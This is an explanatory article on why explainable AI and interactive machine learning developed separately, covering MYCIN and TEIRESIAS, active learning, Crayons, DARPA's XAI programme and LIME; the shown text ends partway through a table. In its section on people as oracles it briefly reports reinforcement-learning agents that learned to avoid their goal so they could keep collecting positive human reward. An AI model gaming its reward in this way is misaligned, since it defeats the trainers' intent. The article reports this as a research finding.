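# Why explainable AI and interactive machine learning grew apart, and what joining them changes about human feedback

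## What do explainable AI and interactive machine learning each try to do?

Explainable AI is research on methods that show people why a machine learning model produced an output, or how the model works in general. Interactive machine learning is research on algorithms and interfaces through which people shape a model while it learns. Explainable AI mostly gives people information about the model through explanations, while interactive machine learning mostly gives the model information from people through corrections. A smaller body of work combines the two, so that someone who sees a model relying on a bad reason can correct the reason as well as the answer.

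### An email filter and its mistake

Suppose an office worker wants a program that sorts her incoming mail into "work" and "personal". Such a program is a classifier, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a casual name for a model that predicts a category. The correct category for a message is its label. Features are the parts of the input that the model can use. Google's examples for a spam detector include the words of the email, the sender's address and the time of day. In training, a learning algorithm uses messages that already have labels to estimate how strongly each feature goes with each label. Those estimates make up the model. Retraining means running this process again once the examples have changed, whether that happens yearly or after every click.

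Now a colleague writes to her about Saturday's baseball game and asks when the team is meeting. The filter puts the message under "work". In the training mail, nearly all of this colleague's messages were about work, as were most messages containing "team" or "meeting", while "baseball" hardly appeared. The worker can see that the label is wrong, but what she can do about it depends on which field's methods the filter uses.

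### Explanation without correction

A filter built with the methods of explainable AI would show the worker which features led it to file the message under "work". The sender's name, "team" and "meeting" would each appear with a score, and "baseball" would appear as weak evidence against "work". The worker would then know why the message was misfiled, but the filter would not have changed, so it would put the colleague's next message about baseball in the same folder.

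In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a short history and survey of explanation methods, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) count debugging and improving a model among the uses of such methods. But they concede that they have mostly treated the model and its data as fixed, and they ask for a more dynamic view that includes how models interact with people. Someone may well improve a model after reading an explanation, but the explanation method itself provides no way to do so.

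*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles and describes static explanations as still predominant, though more designers now experiment with interactive ones. Much of the interactivity it catalogues consists of filtering an explanation, comparing cases or asking a follow-up question, all of which a user can do without changing the model.

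### Correction without explanation

In an interactive system, the worker drags the message into the "personal" folder. The filter treats the move as a corrected label, retrains and sorts her mail again. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) define interactive machine learning by its model updates, which are rapid (the model changes immediately after the input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically).

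In one project, machine learning specialists grouped protein structures for biochemists in a way that contrasts with interactive machine learning. The biochemists would object at a meeting that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small, and the specialists would adjust their parameters before everyone met again. The team grew tired of this and developed algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting. A more familiar example of interactive machine learning is a music or film recommender, which promptly changes its suggestions after a "dislike".

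Amershi and colleagues report that labels were the most popular form of user input in 2014 because they are simple to give. In active learning, perhaps the best-known procedure in the field, the model selects examples, often those with the least certain predictions, and the user only labels them. The system can learn this way without showing the user why it made a mistake. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) complain that the user of a spam filter may "scold the algorithm" for a mistake but has no way to tell it what the mistake was.

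Some interactive systems are less opaque than that. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, who introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to human-computer interaction research in 2003, built Crayons, a program in which users paint strokes on an image to mark foreground and background. After each stroke the program shows how it now divides the picture, so users see at once what their input did. But Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* that users of such systems can reconstruct the model's logic only roughly, from changes in its behaviour, and find it hard to anticipate which input would help.

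### Correcting the answer and correcting the reason

A system that joins the two approaches gives the office worker both the display and a way to act on it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an early model for such systems, a prototype email program called EluciDebug. The program shows the words behind each prediction, with more influential words in larger type, and lets the user add words, remove them or change how much they count. In this approach, called explanatory debugging, the system explains each prediction to the user, and the user explains corrections back to the system. For the baseball message, the worker could remove "team" and add "baseball" as a sign of personal mail.

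She can drag the message to another folder in a second, but the label leaves open what the filter should learn from it. "Personal" could equally mean that mail about baseball is personal, that this colleague's mail is, or that mail about Saturdays is. A simple word-counting filter learns a little of each, so "meeting" now counts slightly toward "personal" too, and a real work message becomes slightly more likely to be misfiled. Kulesza and colleagues give a similar example, where a user files a hockey message from a colleague named Bob under sports and has to hope that the system picks out the topic, not the sender, as the reason.

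More labels would usually correct the error, since work mail from the same colleague would keep arriving and shift the sender's score back. The researchers reply that the hockey season may be over by then. Their argument for correcting reasons therefore depends partly on data being scarce, and it is strongest for a filter that serves one person with a small mailbox.

Explanation correction is feedback in which a person says which of the model's reasons are wrong or missing. People can give it alongside labels. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) describes explanatory interactive learning as an extension of interactive machine learning. In this approach, the system presents its prediction with an explanation, and the person can correct either or both.

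### Four kinds of machine explanation

What a person can correct depends on what the system displays. Teso and colleagues distinguish four kinds of machine explanation in the interactive systems they cover, and illustrate them with a bank's loan decision. The examples below apply the same four kinds to the misfiled email.

| Kind | What it shows | Loan request | Email filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each part of the input contributed to the output | The relative weight of job, salary and age | The sender's name and "team" pushed toward "work" |
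| Influential training examples | Which training cases did most to produce the output | The request resembles one that the bank approved earlier | Three old messages from the same colleague about a project |
| Rules | Conditions that summarise how the model decides | Approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24 | If the sender is a colleague and the text contains "meeting", file under "work" |
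| Concepts | Properties a person would recognise, from which the model decides | The applicant is a professional | The message is about scheduling |

For images, a feature attribution is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the influential pixels. Feature attributions, like example-based and concept-based explanations, explain one decision at a time. Rules more often describe the whole model, so a person who edits one clause may change the outcome for many messages at once.

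An explanation can also show which training examples influenced an output. If one of them is an old message that somebody labelled wrongly, the worker should fix that label and leave the words alone. The direct way to find influential examples is to delete an example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. This takes far too long for a large model, so researchers rely on approximations.

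Concept-based models address a weakness of saliency maps. If a map highlights a red sports car, the model may have responded to the car, to the fact that it is a sports car or to the colour red. The highlighted pixels are the same in each case, so a person who wants to correct the model cannot tell what to object to. Concept-based models avoid this by first detecting properties such as "red" or "car" and then deciding from those properties alone, though someone must choose the properties beforehand.

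Besides these four kinds, Molnar and colleagues also describe counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the output to change. For example, the filter's output would have been "personal" without the word "team".

### Right answers for bad reasons

The office worker noticed her filter's fault because it produced a wrong answer, but many faults of the same type produce right answers. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the correct answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. The standard illustration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier by choosing training pictures with snow behind every wolf and no husky. The model predicted "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose, so it classified a husky standing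 in snow as a wolf.

This model would score very well on pictures chosen in the same way, which makes shortcuts hard to catch by counting errors. Teso and colleagues note that models that rely on shortcuts do badly once the pattern is missing from the data. They mention watermarks on images as one such pattern and COVID-19 diagnosis as a field where the problem has arisen. Correcting labels helps little here, because when the model calls a wolf in the snow a wolf, the label is already right. A saliency map lets a person see that the model relied on the snow and object to that, even though the answer is correct.

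The data don't show which patterns are shortcuts, however, so somebody has to decide which reasons are valid, and that decision can be awkward. Satriani and colleagues trained classifiers to tell men from women in photographs and counted everything inside the person's outline as relevant and everything outside it as irrelevant. The outline includes clothing, so, as they acknowledge, a model that relied on stereotypes about dress would be judged to be using the relevant part of the image. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the mail filter, since for some office workers the sender's name is a good reason to file a message under "work".

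### The claim that the fields grew apart

Researchers use the abbreviation "IML" for both fields. Molnar and colleagues use it for interpretable machine learning, which they treat as another name for explainable AI. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, write "iML" for a process in which end users inspect a model's outputs and give feedback on intermediate results. Teso and colleagues also use the letters in this interactive sense. Anyone who searches the literature for the abbreviation has to check which field each result belongs to. Amershi and colleagues complain that interactive machine learning, or parts of it, also goes by names such as relevance feedback, programming by demonstration and socially guided machine learning, so researchers who do not recognise one another's terms risk duplicating one another's work.

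Teso, Stammer and two colleagues open their 2022 preprint with the claim that the two fields have "traditionally been explored separately", and the 2023 journal version repeats it almost word for word. They write that people in explainable AI are only "passive observers" with no control over the system or its behaviour, and that most research in interactive machine learning does not explicitly consider explanations. They kept this diagnosis unchanged in the journal version but toned down the promised benefits. One such benefit is trust calibration, meaning that people come to trust a model about as much as it deserves. They changed the claim that seeing a machine's explanations "facilitates" this to the claim that it "has the potential to facilitate" it.

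They offer the diagnosis as background to a survey and do not count papers to support it. Others in the area describe the first half in similar terms. Satriani and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that explanation methods mainly provide one-way transparency, with very limited means for people to give feedback. The word "most" in the second half is necessary, because one of the interactive systems that Amershi and colleagues presented in 2014 let users ask a text classifier why it had chosen one category over another. The classifier might answer with a bar graph showing "job" tied more closely to news than to résumés, and users who disagreed could adjust the bars. Todd Kulesza, who led the work on that system, is also an author of the 2014 article and of both papers on explanatory debugging, so the exception comes from a small group of researchers.

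Besides giving a history of the two fields, Teso and colleagues recommend interaction through explanations, arguing that it yields richer human feedback and therefore better systems. The recommendation could fail even if the history is accurate. If people misread explanations, or if correcting an explanation doesn't change how the model makes decisions, then keeping the fields apart did little harm.

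## How did machine learning come to ask people for labels instead of reasons?

In the mid-1970s, researchers at Stanford University built TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert inspect and correct the reasoning of another program, MYCIN. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reaches conclusions by applying rules that specialists have given it. It asked a doctor questions about a patient with an infection, worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. When an expert disagreed with the result, TEIRESIAS took over. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, called explanation a prerequisite to acquiring knowledge. Experts cannot tell what to add until they find out what knowledge the program already contains and how it used that knowledge.

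According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the MYCIN project, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid, when Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the team realised that the same rule in English would tell a doctor why MYCIN was asking a question. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked on a program for kidney failure at MIT, greatly influenced the team. He argued that if experts were to "use and improve the program directly", it had to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that they could correct them. Randall Davis then expanded Shortliffe's command into two. WHY let a user trace a question back to the goal behind it, and HOW showed the reasoning that supported a step. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of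 Production-Based Consultation Systems*, likewise expected that experts who checked MYCIN's reasoning would find rules to refine or add.

### How an expert found a missing rule

Davis published one complete session with TEIRESIAS. MYCIN had named two likely organisms in a patient's bloodstream infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two others, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a species of *Proteus*, were missing. He had corrected only the answer. TEIRESIAS then offered to guide him to the source of the error, and he accepted.

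The program kept a record of each consultation and used it to retrieve Rule 184, which had produced the answer *Pseudomonas*. The expert judged the rule correct but said its first condition should have failed. Rule 184 applies only when MYCIN has not established a broader category for the organism, and he thought MYCIN should have placed this one in the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut.

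TEIRESIAS next looked for the reason MYCIN had not assigned the organism a category. It displayed two rules that could have assigned one and marked the condition that had failed in each. The expert confirmed that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient. The knowledge base, MYCIN's store of rules, was therefore missing a rule, and TEIRESIAS asked him for one that would put the organism in the right category.

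| Rule | Main conditions | Conclusion | Role in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | No category established; Gram-negative (by a standard laboratory stain); rod-shaped; grows with or without oxygen | Weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | Applied, and produced the wrong organism |
| 116 | Stain and shape unknown; meningitis; patient no older than about two months | Weak evidence (0.3) for Enterobacteriaceae | Failed, because MYCIN had a stain result |
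| 050 | Gram-negative; rod-shaped; grows with or without oxygen; patient caught the infection in hospital | Evidence for Enterobacteriaceae | Failed, because the patient caught the infection elsewhere |
| 383 | Bloodstream infection; culture from a normally sterile site; organism entered through the gut | Strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae | Added by the expert |

The numbers are certainty factors, which measure how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion. The expert typed the first two conditions of Rule 383 in ordinary English. TEIRESIAS, which matched keywords and used almost no grammar, turned his two lines into four conditions, and he changed or deleted all of them. TEIRESIAS then compared the corrected rule with existing rules about an organism's category. Most of the rules that mentioned the infection and the culture site also mentioned where the organism had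 entered the body, so it suggested a third condition for this and took the value, the gut, from the patient's record. The expert accepted this suggestion and rejected another.

Finally, TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for his reason for adding the rule, stored his answer for later readers and reran the case. MYCIN now listed *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The new rule had removed all three errors by establishing the category, which blocked Rule 184 and allowed another rule to conclude that the two missing organisms were likely.

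A learning program given only the corrected list of organisms could have changed its rules in many ways to match it. It might have weakened Rule 184, which the expert considered correct, and then missed *Pseudomonas* in later patients. Davis stressed that the context also helped the expert. Saying what a program should know about patients in general is very hard, particularly in a field where nobody has written the knowledge down. It is much easier for an expert to look at one mistake, with the facts and rules behind it, and say what they know that would have prevented it.

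However, the session is a demonstration, not a test. Davis created the fault by deleting a rule and every reference to it, and he chose a rule whose absence would show off many of the program's features. The stored record lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of Rule 383, so he apparently played the expert too. He conceded that the example works well because only one rule was missing. He thought it more useful to acquire rules in groups early in building an expert system, when whole areas of a subject are absent. He also warned that the suggestions depended on the existing rules being a good guide to future ones, and that where they were not, TEIRESIAS might "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

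### Why learned models broke the dialogue

Davis stated two assumptions behind TEIRESIAS. The first is that the program's inference procedure and rule format are already sound, so the expert only has to add to its knowledge. TEIRESIAS let an expert report a wrong conclusion without finding an error in the reasoning, but only as a last resort, because such a report pointed to a fault in the inference procedure, which the expert could not change.

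The second assumption is that the expert can understand the procedure and the format. They must be able to follow the program's behaviour and express their own knowledge in its terms. MYCIN made both fairly easy. Its inference procedure, backward chaining, starts from a question such as which organism is present, finds the rules that could answer it and checks whether their conditions hold, using further rules if necessary. Davis thought a brief account of this and one sample rule would prepare a doctor well enough. The rules also used doctors' vocabulary, because people had written them with doctors in mind.

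People don't write a learned model by hand; an algorithm derives it from data. In the mail filter described earlier, the algorithm estimates a weight for each of several thousand words, and each prediction combines the weights of all the words in a message. Any single weight is easy to read, but a mistake usually results from many small contributions, so the office worker has no single rule like Rule 184 to inspect and approve.

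The text classifier with adjustable bars offers some evidence of how much this matters. Amershi and colleagues report that most participants who used it made their classifiers significantly more accurate, so people could still correct a simple learned model through its reasons. But every participant had difficulties. They struggled to choose which of the thousands of words to adjust, and to understand why adjusting one changed predictions for items that seemed unrelated.

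Neural networks depart further from the assumption, because their internal values emerge from training and need not correspond to anything a doctor has a name for. An expert therefore can't follow a network's reasoning in familiar terms or add new knowledge to it directly. A doctor with Rule 383 in mind would have to find labelled cases that illustrate it, add them to the training data and hope the network learns the right pattern.

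### Learners that supplied their own reasons

Before labels became the usual form of feedback, some researchers tried to spare experts from explaining errors while keeping the explanations. In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) cited as a predecessor TEIRESIAS, which relied on the user to say why a rule had failed. They worked with the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system that infers geological structures from borehole measurements. They stored justifications for its rules, so that when a user corrected a conclusion, the program could work out why a rule might have failed.

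The main example is a rule for recognising a "late fault", a break that occurred after the surrounding rock had become compact. The rule requires a particular pattern in the measurements, less than 50 feet long, just above the fault. The limit is 50 feet because the distorted rock above such a fault is less than 13 feet thick and tilts at less than 75 degrees. The borehole crosses the tilted layer at a slant, so the length of hole inside the layer is the thickness divided by the cosine of the tilt, and 13 / cos 75° is about 50.

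Both figures come from experience on the Gulf Coast. If a user corrects the program's answer by adding a late fault it missed, the program can propose reasons for the error. It can infer that the rule may be too strict, and then that somebody may have set the 13 feet or the 75 degrees too low. But Smith and colleagues had to write the justification by hand, and for this one rule it contained dozens of linked beliefs.

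Tom Mitchell was among the researchers who set out explanation-based learning in 1986. A program that learns this way starts with an example and a domain theory, which is general knowledge about the subject. It uses the theory to prove that the example belongs to a concept, then keeps only the features the proof depends on. Given a single red cup, for instance, it might prove that the object can hold a drink and be lifted because it is light and has a handle, a flat base and a hollow top. The proof doesn't use the colour, so the program leaves it out of the definition. A learner that relied on labels alone would need to see cups of other colours before it could rule out red as a requirement.

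Explanation-based learning offered some protection against shortcuts if someone could write an adequate domain theory. Writing one was plausible for cups and perhaps for faults. But people can usually tell work mail from personal mail, or a hand from the wall behind it, far more easily than they can write a theory of the difference.

### The active learning loop

Davis already knew of programs that generalised from data with little other help from people. He recommended questioning experts chiefly in fields that lacked large data sets, as many then did. He also conceded that data-driven programs can find things nobody knew beforehand, whereas an expert who dictates a rule must already know it and be able to state it precisely. By his reasoning, the case for asking experts would weaken as data accumulated.

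Raw data still need labels, and labels take people's time, which active learning tries to save. The usual procedure works as follows:

1. A person labels a few examples, and the algorithm trains a first model on them.
2. The model makes a prediction for each example in the pool, a large collection without labels.
3. A selection rule scores the examples by how useful their labels are likely to be.
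4. The system shows the person the example with the highest score, and the person supplies its label.
5. The algorithm adds the labelled example to the training data and retrains. The loop returns to step 2 until the model is accurate enough or nobody wants to label any more.

The best-known selection rule is uncertainty sampling. A common version scores each example as 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to its most likely label. Suppose the mail filter gives one message a 97% chance of being work, another an 80% chance of being personal and a third a 52% chance of being work. Their scores are 0.03, 0.20 and 0.48, so the filter selects the third, which has the highest score, for a person to label. A label for the first message would probably only confirm the filter's prediction.

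An idealised case shows how much active learning can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose that 1,000 messages each have a single score, and that those above an unknown cut-off are work and those below it are personal. If a person labels randomly chosen messages, finding the exact cut-off may take hundreds of labels. If the system always asks about the middle message of the range still in doubt, each answer halves that range, and ten labels are enough because ten halvings can narrow 1,024 possibilities to one. Real mail is never this orderly, but Amershi and colleagues note that active learning has reduced the number of labels needed in text classification and object recognition.

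The halving works only if every answer is right. A single wrong label discards the half of the range that contains the cut-off, so the learner asks all its later questions about the wrong half. Practical methods are less brittle, but the idealised case shows that the procedure relies on the person to answer correctly. The technical term for that person is an oracle, a source of answers that the learner can consult at will.

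Wondimu and colleagues trace interactive machine learning back to query learning, a theory of what a learner can find out by asking questions, citing Dana Angluin's 1988 work. In Angluin's theory, the learner could ask for more than labels. In a membership query, it asks whether one example belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, it presents its whole hypothesis, and the oracle either accepts the hypothesis or returns an example on which it fails. Wondimu and colleagues describe a later framework that builds on equivalence queries and tolerates unreliable users, as long as their answers are right more than half the time.

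Active learning, as researchers usually practise it, still closely resembles the membership query. The office worker sees the doubtful message and chooses a folder. She does not see the 52%, the words that produced it or the messages the filter classifies with high confidence. Leaving out those confident cases matters when a model relies on a shortcut. A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow will probably label a husky in the snow as a wolf with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling is unlikely to select the picture that would expose the error.

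Asking only for labels had practical advantages. A label has the same form whatever model receives it, so researchers could replace a word-counting filter with a neural network and leave the person's task unchanged. They could also run experiments without people by taking a data set that already had labels, hiding them, and revealing each one when the algorithm selected that example. Correcting Rule 184, by contrast, required a subject expert and a model that had rules.

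### Drawing a classifier by hand

Some early work in interactive machine learning let people do much more than label examples. Maulsby and Witten (1995), in *Interactive concept learning for end-user applications*, built a learner that included features users suggested and avoided features they rejected. On dialogues from an earlier study with a simulated assistant, it reached 95% of the standard for learning efficiency set in that study.

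Ian Witten also co-wrote *Interactive machine learning: letting users build classifiers* (Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2001), which went further and let people build the whole model. The model was a decision tree, a series of questions about an example's features that leads to a label. According to the documentation for Ware's software, *userClassifier*, the user picks two features, sees the data on a scatter plot and draws a polygon around a group of points. The polygon divides the data in two and becomes a branch of the tree. The user can then divide each part again or hand it to a learning algorithm.

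In this system the person draws the model and so sees all of it. Ware and colleagues found that users could often build good classifiers without help from a learning algorithm, even when they weren't experts in the subject. People did well when a few features were enough for good predictions, but standard algorithms had the advantage when many features mattered in combination. A scatter plot shows two features at a time, so a pattern that involves ten of them together may not be visible in any plot. The method works only while the model is small enough for a person to take in, a limit similar to the one on Davis's second assumption.

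Ware and colleagues used the term "interactive machine learning" in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* two years before Fails and Olsen did, for a process in which users build the classifier themselves. The term came to mean something closer to Fails and Olsen's process, in which users supplied labels and an algorithm built the model.

### Painting labels with Crayons

Fails and Olsen's program, Crayons, was for designers who wanted a computer to respond to camera images, for example by following a hand or the spot of a laser pointer. Anyone can see where the hand is in a picture, but writing a program to find it took weeks or months in Fails and Olsen's experience (*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, 2003) and required knowledge of image processing that few designers had. Davis had excluded such tasks from his own method because he thought the method was unsuited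 to the parts of scene recognition that involve low-level signal processing.

In Crayons, the designer creates a "crayon" for each class, such as skin and background, and each stroke labels the pixels under it. Crayons shows how it classifies every pixel with a transparent coloured overlay on the picture, and the designer paints corrections wherever the colour is wrong. Piater (1999) had already built a related tool, in which users chose new training pixels from those the classifier was getting wrong.

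Fails and Olsen wanted each round of training to take between one and three seconds, since a wait of minutes would break the designer's concentration. That ruled out neural networks, which took too long to train. They chose decision trees, which discard irrelevant features quickly, and simplified the training. The standard algorithm looks for the threshold on each feature that best separates the classes, but Crayons searched only the middle fifth of each feature's values. The resulting trees learned less well from the same examples. They accepted this because a designer who gets an answer in seconds can quickly correct the errors by painting over them.

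Fails and Olsen tested Crayons with five people on four tasks. The participants trained each classifier until it agreed with a careful manual labelling on 98% of pixels. This took 39 seconds on average for a laser spot and 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, and no attempt took longer than seven minutes. Fails and Olsen concluded that Crayons was at least a thousand times faster than programming by hand. They admitted that five users were too few for statistical significance, and the comparison relies on their own estimate of how long programming takes. The test also used the training pictures, so it did not measure how well the classifiers would work on new ones.

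Crayons calculated about 175 features for each pixel, mostly colour values for the pixel and for areas around it. A typical classifier needed between three and fifteen of them, but the program did not show the designer which ones. The classifier was a decision tree, which is among the more readable kinds of model, but Fails and Olsen hid the features because they wanted designers to concentrate on the picture. They observed that people who tried to outguess the classifier took longer than people who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again.

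The film of colour was therefore the designer's only clue to what the classifier had learned, and it showed mistakes well. Four of the five participants said they had mainly watched which parts the program was getting right and wrong. But suppose the hand appears in front of the same blue wall in every training picture. A classifier that finds skin partly by the blue nearby would colour all these pictures correctly, so the designer would have no reason to paint anything. The error would show up only when the hand was in front of a different wall. Fails and Olsen answered that the designer could then add new pictures and correct those too, which is reasonable for a tool whose mistakes are easy to see and do little harm.

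Crayons also left the choice of pixels to the designer. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from Brigham Young University, where Fails and Olsen worked, added active learning to suggest which pixels to label and an estimate of accuracy to indicate when to stop. The designer's feedback still consisted of labels.

### People as poor oracles

In 2014, Amershi and colleagues collected studies of people acting as the oracle. In one, led by Maya Cakmak, participants taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it used active learning, but people found its constant questions annoying and the exchange unbalanced. They also lost their sense of how it learned, and some said they had lost track of what they were teaching. Researchers who built a film recommender that used active learning reported similar reactions.

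Cakmak and colleagues then tried two compromises. In one, the robot asked only under certain conditions, and in the other, it waited until the person invited questions. At least in this setting, both versions learned as fast as the one that had irritated people by asking continually. People preferred both to continual questioning and, given the choice, favoured inviting the questions themselves.

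An oracle also has a fixed idea of the right answer, which people often lack. Students who used the Wekinator, a program that learns to turn gestures into sounds, sometimes changed their goals to suit what the program could learn. A professional cellist training it to recognise her bowing discovered that she bowed less precisely than she had believed. Her examples accurately recorded her playing but didn't match what she had meant to teach.

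People also depart from the oracle's role in systematic ways. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. When two research groups had people give the rewards, the people gave far more positive rewards than negative ones. This causes a problem when the task ends at a goal. If a user gives one point for every step, an agent that reaches the goal in five steps collects five points, while one that wanders for twenty collects twenty. Agents that add up reward over the long term therefore learned to avoid the goal. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who demonstrated the effect, later designed an algorithm that could learn from long-term human reward without learning to avoid the goal.

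Other participants used rewards to express things the interface was not designed to capture. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to train a simulated agent to bake a cake by rewarding what it had just done. They explained that participants could not tell the agent what to do next, but people still rewarded objects they wanted it to pick up, such as an empty bowl within its reach. An agent that treats these rewards as feedback on its last action will misinterpret them. When the researchers changed the interface and the algorithm to accept this kind of guidance, the agent learned significantly better.

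In the study closest to the mail filter, from 2007, Simone Stumpf and colleagues showed people printed mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and let them respond however they liked. The roughly 500 comments included suggestions to use other features, change the importance of existing ones and change what the program extracted from the text. Film viewers also welcomed the chance to be specific. When the recommendation site MovieLens let study participants ask for something like a given film "but less violent", 89% liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it.

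Amershi and colleagues chose these studies to illustrate an argument, not to survey the field completely. They had also worked on several of them, including the robot study and the demonstration that agents avoid the goal. The bias toward positive reward has the firmest support of these findings, because one group observed it and another confirmed it. The evidence that people want to give reasons is more limited. People may enjoy having finer controls and still usually drag messages between folders, and Amershi and colleagues expect them to make the effort only where the benefit seems worth it. Stumpf's participants also wrote on paper, so no classifier changed in response to what they said. Her group later built such feedback into working classifiers, and the explanatory debugging of Kulesza and colleagues grew out of that work.

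## Why did explainable AI treat people as readers and not as teachers?

In August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a four-year programme on explainable AI. Gunning (2016), the programme's manager, told bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to expect eight to twelve development teams, each with roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year, which would total between $26 million and $96 million. The programme's documents reflect one funder's priorities, but they date from the years when explainable AI grew into a large field, and DARPA spelled out in them what an explanation should let a person do.

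### A user who receives a finished system

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described the need for explanations as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of their steps could serve as an explanation. DARPA cited work on MYCIN among its examples. Such systems were expensive to build and coped badly with real conditions, whereas learned models worked better but were harder to explain. This history leaves out the other use of those traces, which was to help experts find and repair faults in the rules.

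DARPA intended the new explanations for "an end user who depends on decisions, recommendations, or actions" that an AI system produces. Its examples include an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate, and an operator who tests a new autonomous system and has to decide how to use it on later missions. Both meet the system after somebody else has trained it. An explanation might help the analyst recognise a false alarm, but in DARPA's example she has no way to correct the algorithm, so it may raise the same alarm again.

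There are good reasons to give such users only an explanation. Armed forces that have tested a drone's control system will not want each operator to alter it. But the office worker's mail filter is different, because only she uses it and she alone decides what counts as personal mail.

### Correction as extra credit

DARPA wanted explanations to help users understand individual decisions, the system's strengths and weaknesses, its likely future behaviour, "and perhaps how to correct the system's mistakes". In his slides, Gunning promised little on that last point. He listed six questions that users ask of an opaque system, then six things that users of an explainable system could say instead. "Why did you do that?" became "I understand why", but "How do I correct an error?" became only "I know why you erred", which doesn't tell the user how to correct it.

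Gunning also proposed five groups of measures for judging explanations and marked one of them, correctability, as "Extra Credit". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reprinted this framework but did not list correctability among the measures for the teams' first evaluations.

| Measure in 2016 | What it covers | In the 2019 list? |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | How clear and useful people find the explanation | Yes |
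| Mental model | Whether people's working idea of how the system decides lets them predict it | Yes |
| Task performance | Whether people make better decisions with the explanation | Yes |
| Trust | Whether people know when to rely on the system | Yes |
| Correctability ("Extra Credit") | Whether people can identify and correct errors, and keep training the system | No |

DARPA expected so little for a technical reason, writing in its call that correcting mistakes "would be beyond the reach of most current machine learning techniques". This was fair for neural networks in 2016, but too pessimistic for simpler models, such as the word-counting classifiers that people had already corrected through explanations.

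The planned evaluation left little room for correction in any case:

1. Developers receive a problem with training data or a simulator.
2. They train an explainable model.
3. They attach an interface that presents the explanations.
4. A user performs a task with the system's decisions and explanations.
5. An evaluator measures the model's accuracy and how far the explanations helped the user.

Users see an explanation only after training is over, and no later step feeds their response back to the model. In 2019, Gunning and Aha described four experimental conditions, none of which let users correct anything: full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations and a conventional system for comparison.

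DARPA accepted that people might have to help while a model was learning, but encouraged developers to avoid "a human-intensive knowledge engineering effort". Knowledge engineering, which TEIRESIAS had tried to speed up, was the slow work of extracting rules from experts. DARPA acknowledged that interactive machine learning posed many interesting research problems, but said the programme was most interested in explaining models to end users.

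### What DARPA took from interactive machine learning

Even so, DARPA's example of a good explanation interface came from interactive machine learning. In its call, DARPA directed bidders to the 2015 paper by Kulesza and colleagues on EluciDebug, an email program whose users correct the words behind a prediction. DARPA praised how they had derived principles, built a prototype from them and evaluated its explanations. It called the work basic because the classifier was very simple, and asked bidders to explain more complex models. In describing the work, DARPA did not mention that EluciDebug's users could also change the classifier, although that was the program's purpose.

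DARPA did try to bring the two research communities together. It thought breakthroughs were more likely to come from the right combination of machine learning and human-computer interaction, so it asked for proposals that developed the model and the interface jointly. Gunning told bidders each development team should include a group from each field. The correctability measure was optional, but it included continuous training.

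Some of the eleven teams that DARPA chose planned to do more than the call required. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists a team led by the Palo Alto Research Center that planned a module for test pilots to "refine and train the system". A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas planned to let users correct the underlying model and add background knowledge. The Oregon State University team included Margaret Burnett and Weng-Keen Wong, who had worked on EluciDebug and knew how to build systems that users could correct. But the team's interface for this project was for acceptance testing, in which test pilots judge an AI system's decisions before anyone relies on it.

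### How LIME explains any classifier

The call also cites *Why Should I Trust You?*, the 2016 paper with the wolves in the snow, as an example of inferring an explanation from a model's inputs and outputs. The method in *Why Should I Trust You?* is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any classifier, because it only needs to run the classifier and does not look inside. To explain why the mail filter put the baseball message under "work", LIME would proceed as follows:

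1. It makes thousands of variants of the message by deleting words at random.
2. It runs each variant through the filter and records the probability of "work".
3. It gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original message.
4. It fits a simple formula that adds up one score for each word still present, so that the totals come as close as possible to the filter's probabilities.
5. It keeps only a few words in the formula, often ten, and shows their scores to the user.

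Suppose the filter gives these answers:

| Deleted from the message | Probability of "work" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
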